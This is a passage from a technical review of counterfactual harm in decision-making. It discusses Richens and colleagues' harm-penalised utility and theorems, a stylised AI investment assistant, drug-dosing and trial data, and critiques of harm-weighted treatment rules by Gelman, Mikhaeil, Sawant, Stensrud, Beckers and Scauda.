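
where λ is the harm weight. If λ is zero, V is ordinary utility. If λ is positive, the agent accepts an extra unit of expected harm only in return for at least 1 + λ extra units of expected benefit.

If the allergy is independent of a patient's natural robustness, half of the patients who die on treatment 2 would have survived untreated. Each death on treatment 2 therefore has an expected harm of 0.5 and a score of −0.5λ. A patient who dies on treatment 1 would have died anyway, so both the harm and the score are zero. The average scores are 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5λ = 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2. If the formulas changed as described above, the penalty would move to treatment 1 without anyone rewriting the objective, as long as the agent's causal model included the change.

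### Alice's investment

Richens and colleagues compare this penalty with a variance penalty in an invented example. Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can do one of three things:

- multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, which multiplies the return by K
- make a clever trade that adds a certain $10 to the return
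- cancel the investment and give Alice back her $80.

The default is to leave the investment alone (K = 1). An agent that maximises the average return chooses K = 20, so if Alice would have lost $100 under the default, she now loses $2,000.

An agent that penalizes variance with weight β never chooses the trade. It scores the trade at 110 − 10,000β, cancelling at 80, and multiplication by K at 100K − 10,000βK². The best K is 1/(200β), up to the limit of 20, and when the best K is below 20, multiplying scores 1/(4β). Cancelling beats the trade when β is above 0.003, and multiplying beats it when β is 0.003 or less.

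Under the formulas given by Richens and colleagues, this agent multiplies the investment by at least 1.6 when β is below 0.003125 and cancels it when β is higher. It never reduces the investment, although they describe the agent as reducing or cancelling it. If cancelling were impossible, the agent would make the trade for β between about 0.0032 and 0.0078 and shrink the investment only at higher values.

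The variance-averse agent rates the trade $10 above leaving the investment alone, whatever β is. But it rejects the trade because the trade leaves Alice exposed to the market, and the agent's score counts losses the market would have caused anyway the same as losses the agent causes. Alice might reasonably care about the difference, since she chose the investment but did not choose to have her assistant cancel it just before it paid off.

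A harm-averse agent counts only losses relative to the default as harm. The trade causes no harm, since Alice gets $10 more whatever the market does. Multiplying by a K above 1 makes her worse off only when the return is negative, and the expected harm is $8.33 for each unit of K above 1. Cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, because she would often have earned more than $80. The agent makes the trade if λ is above about 11.9, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

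An agent with λ = 10, which weighs harm eleven times as heavily as benefit, still invests twenty times as much as Alice chose to. Alice then has a 16% chance of losing money, with an average loss of about $1,050 when she does. Penalising harm does not replace ordinary caution about risk. An agent could combine the two if the utility in V were curved, so that large losses counted for more than their dollar value.

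It is also unusually easy here to pair the outcome of one action with what another would have produced. The market will move the same way whatever the assistant does with Alice's $80, so anyone who sees that movement can work out what the untouched investment would have paid. A score that treated the movement as part of the outcome could penalize harm directly. Doctors have no record of how a treated patient would have fared untreated.

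### Changes in the environment

Richens and colleagues prove three theorems about which objectives remain safe when circumstances change. They call an action *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if at least one policy that maximises it might choose a strictly harmful action.

The theorems concern changes in how outcomes arise from actions, such as the new drug formulas. The agent may retrain after the change but keeps its objective. Two of the theorems also require *outcome dependence*, which means that for any two of the actions concerned, the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the other. For instance, the condition fails if a patient would rather die treated than survive untreated.

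- **Theorem 2.** Harm-penalised utility with any positive λ is never strictly harmful, whatever the utility function, environment or default.
- **Theorem 3.** If, in some context, the user's utility is outcome dependent for the default and one other action, there is a change in the environment after which maximising that utility is strictly harmful.
- **Theorem 4.** If, in some context, the user's utility is outcome dependent for the default and two other actions, then for every outcome-only objective there is a change after which it is strictly harmful.

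Theorem 2 follows almost directly from the definitions. If another action had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, it would have a higher harm-penalised score, so the agent would have chosen it instead.

To prove Theorem 3, Richens and colleagues change the environment so that the default and the other action have equal expected utility and uncertain, independent outcomes. They measure harm against the default, so the default does no harm, but the other action then makes some people worse off than the default would. An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either action and might choose the harmful one. Breaking ties in favour of the default would prevent this when there are only two actions.

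Tie-breaking is not enough when there are two actions besides the default. Suppose the default and two drugs each lead to 50% survival. The table shows, for two possible worlds, the share of patients who would die with each option but survive with the default.

| | Survival in both worlds | Harm in world A | Harm in world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Drug 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
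| Drug 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

In world A, drug 1 saves exactly the patients who would die under the default and kills the rest. In world B, it changes nobody's outcome. Survival with drug 2 is independent of survival under the default in both worlds.

An outcome-only objective must rank the drugs the same way in both worlds, because the outcome distributions are the same. An agent choosing between them may therefore do needless harm in world A if the objective rates drug 1 at least as highly as drug 2, and in world B if it rates drug 2 at least as highly as drug 1. This is true however the objective calculates its score, whether it uses curved utilities, variance penalties, averages of the worst outcomes, or other penalties that a designer sets or the agent learns from feedback.

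The statement of Theorem 4 omits an exception. An agent that always takes the default action is never strictly harmful, because the default does zero harm and no action can do less. A designer can produce such an agent with an outcome-only objective that always gives the default the highest score. The proof avoids this case by making the agent choose between the other actions.

When patients care only about survival, an outcome-only objective can avoid strict harm in every environment only if it never prefers a drug to the default. Such an objective is not much use to a doctor, because following it would mean never prescribing anything but the default. Suppose instead that an objective prefers drug 1 to the default at some pair of survival rates, and that drug 2 has the same survival rate as drug 1. A doctor following the objective must then choose one of the drugs, and there is a possible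 world in which the chosen drug does more harm than the other.

### What the theorems take for granted

All three theorems use a person-by-person measure of harm. In both worlds in the table, every option has the same survival rate, so none does interventionist harm. Someone who accepts the interventionist definition would see no failure in choosing either drug. Koch and Imai trace outcome-only preferences to an axiom under which a decision-maker is indifferent to what would have happened otherwise. Theorem 4 shows what follows from accepting that axiom, but it isn't a reason to reject the axiom unless one already cares about the difference between worlds A and B.

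The theorems also compare agents with different information. Worlds A and B would produce the same results in a trial of any size, so a harm-averse agent can tell them apart only if it has a causal model that specifies how each patient's outcome with a drug relates to that patient's outcome without it. Theorem 2 assumes that this model is correct. If the agent has the model for world A but works in world B, and must choose one of the drugs, it will avoid the harmless drug 1 and prescribe drug 2, which kills half of the patients who would otherwise survive. It then does the same needless harm as an outcome-only agent, even though its objective is sound.

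Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent will rarely know the true causal model of a complex situation. They suggest replacing the harm in the penalty with the largest harm consistent with the data, so that the agent never exceeds the chosen ratio of harm to benefit.

For treatments 1 and 2, the upper limit on harm is 0.2, so the agent gives both the same score, 0.8 − 0.2λ. If λ exceeds 1.5, it prefers leaving patients untreated, with 50% survival, to using treatment 1, which harms nobody. The limit keeps the agent from underestimating harm, but also makes it reject some harmless treatments.

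Richens and colleagues also point to deep-learning systems that have made promising counterfactual inferences, for example about medical images. Such a system could fit every observed outcome and still be wrong about which outcome under one treatment pairs with which outcome under another. Computer simulations are an exception, because researchers can rerun a simulated patient with the same random numbers and a different treatment.

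Theorem 4 shows that a damaging change exists, but not that it is likely. The proof constructs the change to defeat a given objective. A designer who knows which changes are plausible might find an outcome-only objective that is safe under all of them, but would need causal knowledge to find it.

### The best dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues also tried their penalty on real data about aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, had pooled five randomised trials that compared several doses with a placebo. The trials measured symptoms on a scale of 30 items, each scored from 1 to 7. Crippa and Orsini estimated that the average improvement over placebo peaked at 10.4 points at 19.3 mg a day and was slightly smaller at higher doses.

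Richens and colleagues turned this curve into a model of individual patients, in which the improvement on a dose of a milligrams is

y = θ₁a + θ₂f(a) + ε

The function f bends the line into a curve. The coefficients θ₁ and θ₂ are normally distributed, with means of 0.937 and −1.156 and variances of 0.03 and 0.10, and ε is random noise. Utility is the improvement in symptoms and the default is a dose of zero, so the drug harms a patient if their symptoms improve less with it than without it.

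With no penalty, the best dose is 19.3 mg a day. With a penalty of λ = 100, it falls to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues report that a lower dose can reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the average improvement by only 2%. By their formula, that dose is about 16.3 mg. At 17.3 mg, expected harm falls by about 78% and the average improvement by 0.9%.

These are large percentages of a tiny amount of harm. At 19.3 mg, the formula gives an expected harm of about 0.005 points, compared with an average improvement of 10.4, so a 90% reduction amounts to less than 0.005 points per patient. This is why λ has to be as high as 100 to lower the dose by 2 mg. The study therefore gives little support to Richens and colleagues' conclusion that ignoring harm will often lead to extreme amounts of it. Using only the average curve, Crippa and Orsini had already noted that about 10.4 mg gives 80% of the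 maximum improvement and might avoid some side effects, which the harm calculation leaves out.

The figure of 0.005 also depends on how the model pairs each patient's outcomes. Richens and colleagues assume that ε is the same for a patient with and without the drug, so it cancels out of the comparison and the drug can harm a patient only through unusual values of θ₁ and θ₂. But the variances of these coefficients, 0.03 and 0.10, measure Crippa and Orsini's uncertainty about the average curve, not differences between patients. More trials would shrink the variances, and the calculated harm with them, even if patients responded as before. Richens and colleagues also treat the two coefficients as independent, whereas Crippa and Orsini estimated a covariance of −0.05. Including it would reduce the calculated harm to practically zero.

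The real harm could be much larger. In one of the five trials, patients improved by an average of 15.5 points on 15 mg of the drug and 2.9 points on placebo, with standard deviations of 26.5 and 24.3. Suppose both sets of outcomes are normally distributed. If patients would rank in the same order on the drug as on placebo, expected harm is practically zero. If the two outcomes are independent, expected harm is about 9 points, and 36% of patients do worse on the drug than they would on placebo. Expected harm probably lies between these values, since how ill a patient is affects both outcomes, but the trial can't show where.

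Richens and colleagues use the same model to show how a variance penalty can go wrong. They add a source of variation that is large in untreated patients and falls to zero at 20 mg. A variance-averse agent then chooses a dose below 19.3 mg, for example 17.3 mg when β is about 0.2. They report that the agent's dose is both less effective and more harmful than 19.3 mg. It is less effective, but whether it is more harmful depends on how outcomes at different doses are paired. The table gives the expected harm, in points, under two versions of the model with the same distribution of outcomes at every dose.

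| | 17.3 mg | 19.3 mg |
|---|---|---|
| One random factor per patient determines all the variation | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| The new variation is independent of the variation in θ₁ and θ₂ | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Richens and colleagues say that the variance-averse agent's dose does more harm, which is true if there is a single random factor. But they write the equation with independent sources of variation, and in that case the dose does less harm.

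## What happens when individual harms count for more than gains

Richens and colleagues' harm-penalised utility works for any number of actions and outcomes. In 2024, Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and Zhichao Jiang published a simpler rule for two options and a yes-or-no outcome. As Sawant and Stensrud describe it, each person whom a treatment benefits adds a gain g to its score, and each person whom it harms subtracts a loss l, which is at least as large as g. A doctor should treat if

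g × P(benefit) − l × P(harm) ≥ 0

Write l = (1 + λ)g, where λ is the harm weight, and h for the fraction harmed. Since P(benefit) = ATE + h, dividing by g turns the condition into

ATE − λh ≥ 0

The rule follows the average when λ = 0 and counts a harm twice as much as a benefit when λ = 1. Any positive λ violates gain equality, so a trial usually gives only a range for the score. People who prefer the average also object that the extra weight on harms leads to more deaths, can lead to absurd recommendations and can rank treatments inconsistently.

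### Lives lost

Dawid and Senn describe their ethical objection as their "simplest, but most incisive." The expected number of recoveries equals the number expected if nobody took the treatment, plus the sum of the conditional average effects for everyone who takes it. Doctors therefore maximize expected recoveries by treating everyone whose conditional effect is positive and nobody whose effect is negative. Making different choices with the same information can only lower that number.

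Giving extra weight to harms can lead to many more deaths. A doctor with λ = 2 would withhold the drug that saves 49% of men and kills 21%, so 79 of every 100 men would die instead of 51. A doctor with λ = 1 would give them the drug, but would reject one that saved 66% and killed 34%.

Supporters of the rule can answer that they aren't trying to maximize recoveries and accept that there will be fewer. The objection assumes that only the number of recoveries matters, and few people believe that without exception, since killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, for his organs would also raise the number of survivors. But Billy would die for the sake of other people, whereas each man with the disease raises his own chance of survival from 21% to 49% by taking the drug. Nobody can tell beforehand which men the drug will kill, so a doctor who withholds it to prevent those deaths makes each man more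 likely to die.

The rule also favours whatever people call the default. Suppose a second hospital already gives the drug to all such men, and its doctors also use λ = 2. Stopping the drug would benefit 21% and harm 49%, for a score of −0.28 − 2 × 0.49 = −1.26, so the doctors keep giving it. The patients at the two hospitals are identical and the doctors have the same values, but 79 men in 100 die at the first hospital and 51 at the second.

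When doses are scarce, giving harms extra weight can reduce the net number of lives saved very little. Mueller and Pearl's drug saves 27.9% of women and kills none. Dawid and Senn would hand out scarce doses in order of conditional average effect, which puts men first by a tenth of a percentage point. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, consider it uncontroversial that women should come first. If 1,000 doses go to women instead of men, the net number of lives saved falls from 280 to 279, and the number of people the drug kills falls from 210 to zero.

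### Two guns and two antidotes

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025) test the extra weight on harms in a case where the right answer seems obvious. A player must fire a six-chamber gun at himself, but may switch to a seven-chamber gun. Each gun holds one bullet. The spins are independent, so there are 6 × 7 = 42 equally likely pairs of chambers. The table shows the scores for switching with λ = 1.

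| | Pairs of chambers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Player survives with either gun | 30 | 0 |
| Player dies with either gun | 1 | 0 |
| Switching saves the player | 6 | +6 |
| Switching kills the player | 5 | −10 |
| **Total** | **42** | **−4** |

The score is negative, so under the rule the player should keep the gun with a 1/6 risk of death and refuse the one with a 1/7 risk. The same is true for any λ above 0.2.

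The advice also depends on how the two guns' outcomes are linked, even though this makes no difference to the player's chances with either gun. Suppose both guns are electronic and use the same random number between 0 and 1. The first fires if the number is below 1/6, and the second if it is below 1/7. Anyone who would survive the first gun would also survive the second, so switching to the second harms nobody and the rule recommends it.

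Gelman and Mikhaeil think the extra weight can be reasonable in some cases. They imagine a snakebite that is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails in the 1/7 who have a different, unrelated condition. Everyone must get the same antidote. Of every 42 patients, seven would die with the current antidote and six with the new one. One patient would die with either, so switching would save six and kill five. The arithmetic is the same as for the guns, but here the five are particular people whose genes make the new antidote useless to them. Gelman and Mikhaeil think the rule can reasonably favour the current antidote in this case.

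Letting potential outcomes be random separates the two cases. With the guns, only the spin decides whether a player survives, so the extra weight applies to each player's chance of survival, as in the version of the game described earlier. Switching raises that chance, so there is no decrease to penalise. With the antidotes, a patient's genes fix the outcome, so the weight applies to each patient before averaging.

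Many treatments mix both kinds of variation. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest headaches as an example, because some are migraines that don't respond to the current treatment. Suppose half of patients have migraines. The current treatment relieves none of the migraines and 80% of the other headaches, while a new one relieves 50% of the migraines and 60% of the others. Switching raises the average relief rate from 40% to 55%. If relief is a matter of chance among patients without migraines, switching lowers each one's chance of relief by 20 percentage points, and the score at λ = 1 is 0.15 − ½ × 0.20 = +0.05. If instead every patient has a fixed outcome with each treatment, and the two outcomes are independent within each group, the new treatment harms 16% of all patients and the score is −0.01. The doctor should switch in the first case but not in the second, although a trial would give the same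 results in both.

It is hard to say which variation should count as chance. In another of Gelman and Mikhaeil's examples, a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could arrange to lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7 instead. The numbers are fixed, but Gelman and Mikhaeil say it could make sense to treat them as random, because the customers at risk don't differ from the others in any relevant way. The test, then, is whether the people who lose have something relevant in common. But a single snakebite patient whose genes nobody knows is in much the same position as the Russian roulette player. The new antidote raises the patient's chance of survival from 5/6 to 6/7, and the patient has little reason to care whether the result depends on genes or a spinning cylinder.

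The remedy also makes the rule more like a comparison of averages. Among people who share every relevant fixed characteristic, a fall in each person's chance of survival is the same as a fall in the group's average. The extra weight on harms then affects a choice only when one such group gains and another loses, as with the additive that helped adults and hurt children.

Mikhaeil returned to the example in May 2026 in *The Application Matters*, which quotes a reply by Koch and co-authors. They say a doctor could reasonably prefer standard care in a case with the same numbers, since a utility function expresses the decision-maker's preferences and is "inherently subjective and context-dependent". Mikhaeil concedes that the gun result may show only that nobody has such preferences about guns, but asks whether doctors should have them about patients. Mikhaeil reads "first, do no harm" as a commitment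 to respect each patient, and accordingly would have statisticians estimate benefits and risks and leave the trade-off to doctor and patient.

This argument counts against any fixed λ, including zero. Patients who weigh the risks for themselves may want the two separate probabilities that Mueller and Pearl would give them. A regulator who approves a drug for everyone has no single patient to consult and must choose a value for λ.

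### Going round in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud's main objection is that minimising counterfactual harm can rank treatments in a circle. They start with a doctor who gives harm no extra weight and switches treatments whenever the switch benefits at least as many patients as it harms. In their tuberculosis example, the six outcomes run from 1 (death within a year) to 6 (cure without side effects):

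- With no treatment, 1/6 of patients get outcome 1 and 5/6 get outcome 4.
- With strong antibiotics, half get outcome 2 and half get outcome 5.
- With weak antibiotics, 5/6 get outcome 3 and 1/6 get outcome 6.

As an earlier section showed, strong antibiotics leave at least 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 of patients worse off than no treatment would. They harm at most 1/2 of patients, the share who get outcome 2. The same reasoning gives the other limits.

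| Switch | Share who benefit | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics to no treatment | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

The doctor accepts all three switches, and the patient ends up back where they started. Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from sets of dice in which each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first.

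Extra weight on harm does not cause the circle. In this example it would prevent the circle, because a doctor with λ above 1 rejects the first two switches whatever the pairing. But with more treatments, a circle can still occur at a larger weight. With ten treatments, each switch could move nine in ten patients up one step and drop the rest from the top step to the bottom.

The circle requires two conditions. First, the doctor counts patients and ignores how much each gains or loses. Sawant and Stensrud point out that preventing a death then counts no more than sparing a cured patient some side effects. Second, the doctor judges each switch against the previous treatment, so the default changes. If the default stays the same, each treatment gets a single score, and the scores rank the treatments consistently. The table gives the share who benefit minus the share harmed.

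| Default | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 to 1/3 | −2/3 to −1/3 |
| Strong antibiotics | −1/3 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1/3 |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/3 to 2/3 | −1/3 to 0 | 0 |

No row contains a circle, but each row has a different winner (or, in extreme cases, a tie for first place). So which treatment patients get depends on the default. In medicine, the default tends to change, because a drug that wins one trial often becomes the standard of care in the next. A regulator who counted patients and updated the standard after every trial could end up back at the original treatment.

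Accounting for the size of gains and losses prevents this cycle even if the default moves. Suppose a doctor switches only when the rise in expected utility is greater than λ times the expected harm. Expected harm cannot be negative, so for any λ of zero or more, every switch raises expected utility and no series of switches can lead back to the start. The result is therefore an objection to counting the people harmed without considering how badly they are harmed, not to Richens and colleagues' penalty.

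### Whether response types exist

For the men in the drug example, the trial alone only narrows h to a range, so the score at λ = 2 could be anywhere from −0.14 to +0.28. Two doctors with the same values and the same trial data could therefore disagree about the treatment.

If Dawid and Senn are right to doubt that patients have fixed response types, h may have no true value. Besides doubting determinism, they point out that the outcome may depend on events after treatment begins, which are hard to include in a type that the patient has beforehand.

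In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) looks for a compromise between Dawid and Pearl. Pearl turns a model that involves chance into a deterministic one by adding a hidden variable that records each person's response type. Beckers proves that such a variable need not correspond to anything real, even if the world is deterministic at the most detailed level.

In a simplified version of the proof, a body can be in exactly three states, which lead to death, partial recovery and full recovery respectively. None of these states can be divided further. A medical record shows only whether a patient is in the first state, so it doesn't determine whether the other patients will recover partly or fully. Pearl's method adds a variable that does determine this, and every patient must have a value of it, including those in the first state. That would divide the first state in two, one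 part for patients who would otherwise have recovered partly and one for those who would have recovered fully. But by assumption the state can't be divided, so nothing about these patients determines which recovery they would have had.

Beckers answers the objection that the record uses badly chosen categories by arguing that nobody has a good rule for choosing better ones, and that there is no agreed way to restate many useful categories in finer detail. "Taking the drug" may be one such category, since it covers many possible doses, times and batches, and perhaps nothing determines which of these an untreated patient would have had if treated.

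Like *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers treats a person's outcomes under different options as independent once a model includes every real influence on them. This gives definite answers to counterfactual questions, whereas Dawid concludes that counterfactuals are meaningless. Suppose the men's recovery rates of 49% with the drug and 21% without it already took every influence into account. The drug would then harm 10.7% of them, the figure given earlier for independent outcomes. A man who recovered with the drug would have had a 79% chance of not recovering without it, whereas the trial data alone would allow any figure from 57% to 100%.

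Doctors almost never know every influence on a patient. Beckers expects the method to be most useful for systems people have built, such as manufacturing processes and computer programs, including AI systems.

The two guns meet Beckers's condition if the spins are pure chance. The method then confirms that switching to the seven-chamber gun harms the player with probability 5/42. Under the weighted rule, that probability is what favors the more dangerous gun. A definite value of h therefore does not show that h deserves extra weight.

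### Learning from adjusted records

Two methods from 2026 give up some average gain to reduce individual harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from May, is for decisions that doctors repeat over time. In reinforcement learning, software learns which action to take in each situation to maximize the total outcome over time. In the paper's opening example, four patients have either surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

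The method adjusts past records before the software learns from them:

1. For each action and each kind of patient, estimate the mean outcome and its standard deviation.
2. From these, estimate the chance that the action leaves a patient worse off than a fixed reference action would.
3. Subtract β times this chance from the recorded outcome, where β sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Run an ordinary learning algorithm on the adjusted records.

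The second step needs a number that the records do not contain, the correlation ρ between a patient's outcomes under the two actions. If both outcomes are normally distributed, with means m₁ for the action and m₀ for the reference and standard deviations s₁ and s₀, then

chance of harm = Φ((m₀ − m₁)/s), where s² = s₁² + s₀² − 2ρs₁s₀

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose an action raises the mean by 1 and both standard deviations are 2. The chance of harm is 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if ρ is 0.5, and zero if ρ is 1. The researchers recommend trying several values of ρ to see whether the conclusions change.

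In one simulation, a penalty of β = 0.1 reduced average harm by 44% and the total outcome by only 2%. The main text gives β as 0.5 for this result, but the paper's detailed figures show that β = 0.5 reduced harm by 66% and the total outcome by 26%. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 did not reduce harm further, and it lowered the total outcome below that of choosing actions at random.

Another test of the method used monthly records of 8,916 HIV patients over five years, with four drug combinations. The ranges in the table cover ρ = 0, 0.5 and 1.

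| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment as recorded | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Learned without a penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| β = 3 | 5.32–5.70 | 12.2–13.0% |
| β = 5 | 5.09–5.25 | 8.1–11.3% |
| β = 7 | 4.90–5.10 | 6.5–7.7% |

The paper reports that the method reduces harm by about 70% with a comparable outcome, but at the penalties that achieve this, the outcome is 13% to 19% lower than without a penalty, though still well above that of the recorded treatment. The test is also weaker than it looks because the patients are synthetic and the harm rates are calculated with the formula above, not observed. The formula depends on ρ, yet the policy learned without a penalty has the same harm rate at every value of ρ, so the researchers apparently used one fixed value to score all the policies. In that case, the table does not show how much harm the policies would do if that value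 were wrong.

### Ranking groups by gain and possible harm

Scauda and colleagues' method, from August 2026, caps expected harm instead of penalizing it. It starts from the treatments people already get and searches for the changes that most raise the average outcome while keeping expected harm below the cap in the worst case consistent with the data.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the solution is simple. Divide people into groups by their features and current treatment, and give each group a priority score:

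score = average gain from switching to the group's best treatment ÷ largest possible share harmed by the switch

The doctor then switches the groups in order of their scores until the worst-case harm reaches the cap. If only part of the last group can switch without exceeding the cap, the doctor chooses who switches by lot. A group's score is also the largest λ at which a doctor who assumed the worst-case harm would switch that group.

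The paper's example has two kinds of people and three treatments, here called A, B and C. B is best for the first kind and C for the second. Each combination of kind and current treatment makes up a sixth of the population. People already on their best treatment stay on it, and the table shows the other four groups.

| Kind of person, current treatment | Success now | Success after switch | Gain | Most harmed | Score |
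|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind, A | 15% | 65% | 50 points | 15% | 3.3 |
| First kind, C | 20% | 65% | 45 points | 20% | 2.25 |
| Second kind, A | 55% | 95% | 40 points | 5% | 8 |
| Second kind, B | 65% | 95% | 30 points | 5% | 6 |

Ranking by average gain puts both groups of the first kind ahead of both groups of the second, while ranking by score puts them behind. If the cap is 2.5% of the population, a policymaker who went by average gain would fill it with people from the first group in the table, raising overall success by 8.3 percentage points. One who went by score could switch everyone of the second kind and a third of that first group, raising overall success by 14.4 points.

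Scauda and colleagues call the method "leapfrogging" because nobody moves to an intermediate treatment. For the second kind of person, moving from A to B would add 10 points and might harm up to 35%, whereas moving straight to C adds 40 points and harms at most 5%. Skipping the intermediate treatment works for all yes-or-no outcomes, but not always for others. Suppose everyone now has a treatment under which 70% of people get 0 and the rest get 2. Under a second treatment everybody gets 1, and under a third 40% get 0 and 60% get 2. Moving everyone to the second treatment raises the average to 1, with a worst-case expected harm of 0.3. Moving two-thirds of people to the third treatment achieves the same average, but with a worst-case expected harm of 0.4, even though the third treatment has the higher mean.

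Because the score is based on the worst case, it can miss differences in harm that matter. Richens and colleagues' treatments 1 and 2 both score 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. From trial data alone, Mueller and Pearl's drug could harm up to 21% of either sex, so the scores are 0.28/0.21 for men and 0.279/0.21 for women, and men rank first after all. Only the survey of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug shows that it is safe for women. Assuming that a person's potential outcomes are not negatively correlated narrows the range of possible harm, but it also changes the ranking. In the example above, it moves people of the first kind on A ahead of people of the second kind on B.

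Scauda and colleagues tried the method on data from I-SPY2, a breast cancer trial, covering 987 patients, four cancer subtypes and ten treatment arms. A good outcome meant that no invasive cancer remained at surgery. They ranked the combinations of subtype and treatment by how urgent it was to move patients to a different treatment. Both the average gain and the score that rules out negative correlation put only one combination in the top tier, triple-negative cancer with the control treatment. Of these patients, 16 of 85 had a good outcome, compared with 19 of 29 triple-negative patients who received pembrolizumab. The worst-case score added two more groups to the top tier, both also on the control treatment.

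These rankings are uncertain. In simulations with groups as small as those in the trial, the method found only about half of the combinations that belonged in the top three or top six. The trial also changed patients' chances of getting each treatment as results came in, and not every treatment was available to every patient, so the raw success rates may be misleading. Scauda and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration and warn against using it as clinical advice. They also note that the cap applies to the whole population and does not guarantee protection for any person or subgroup.
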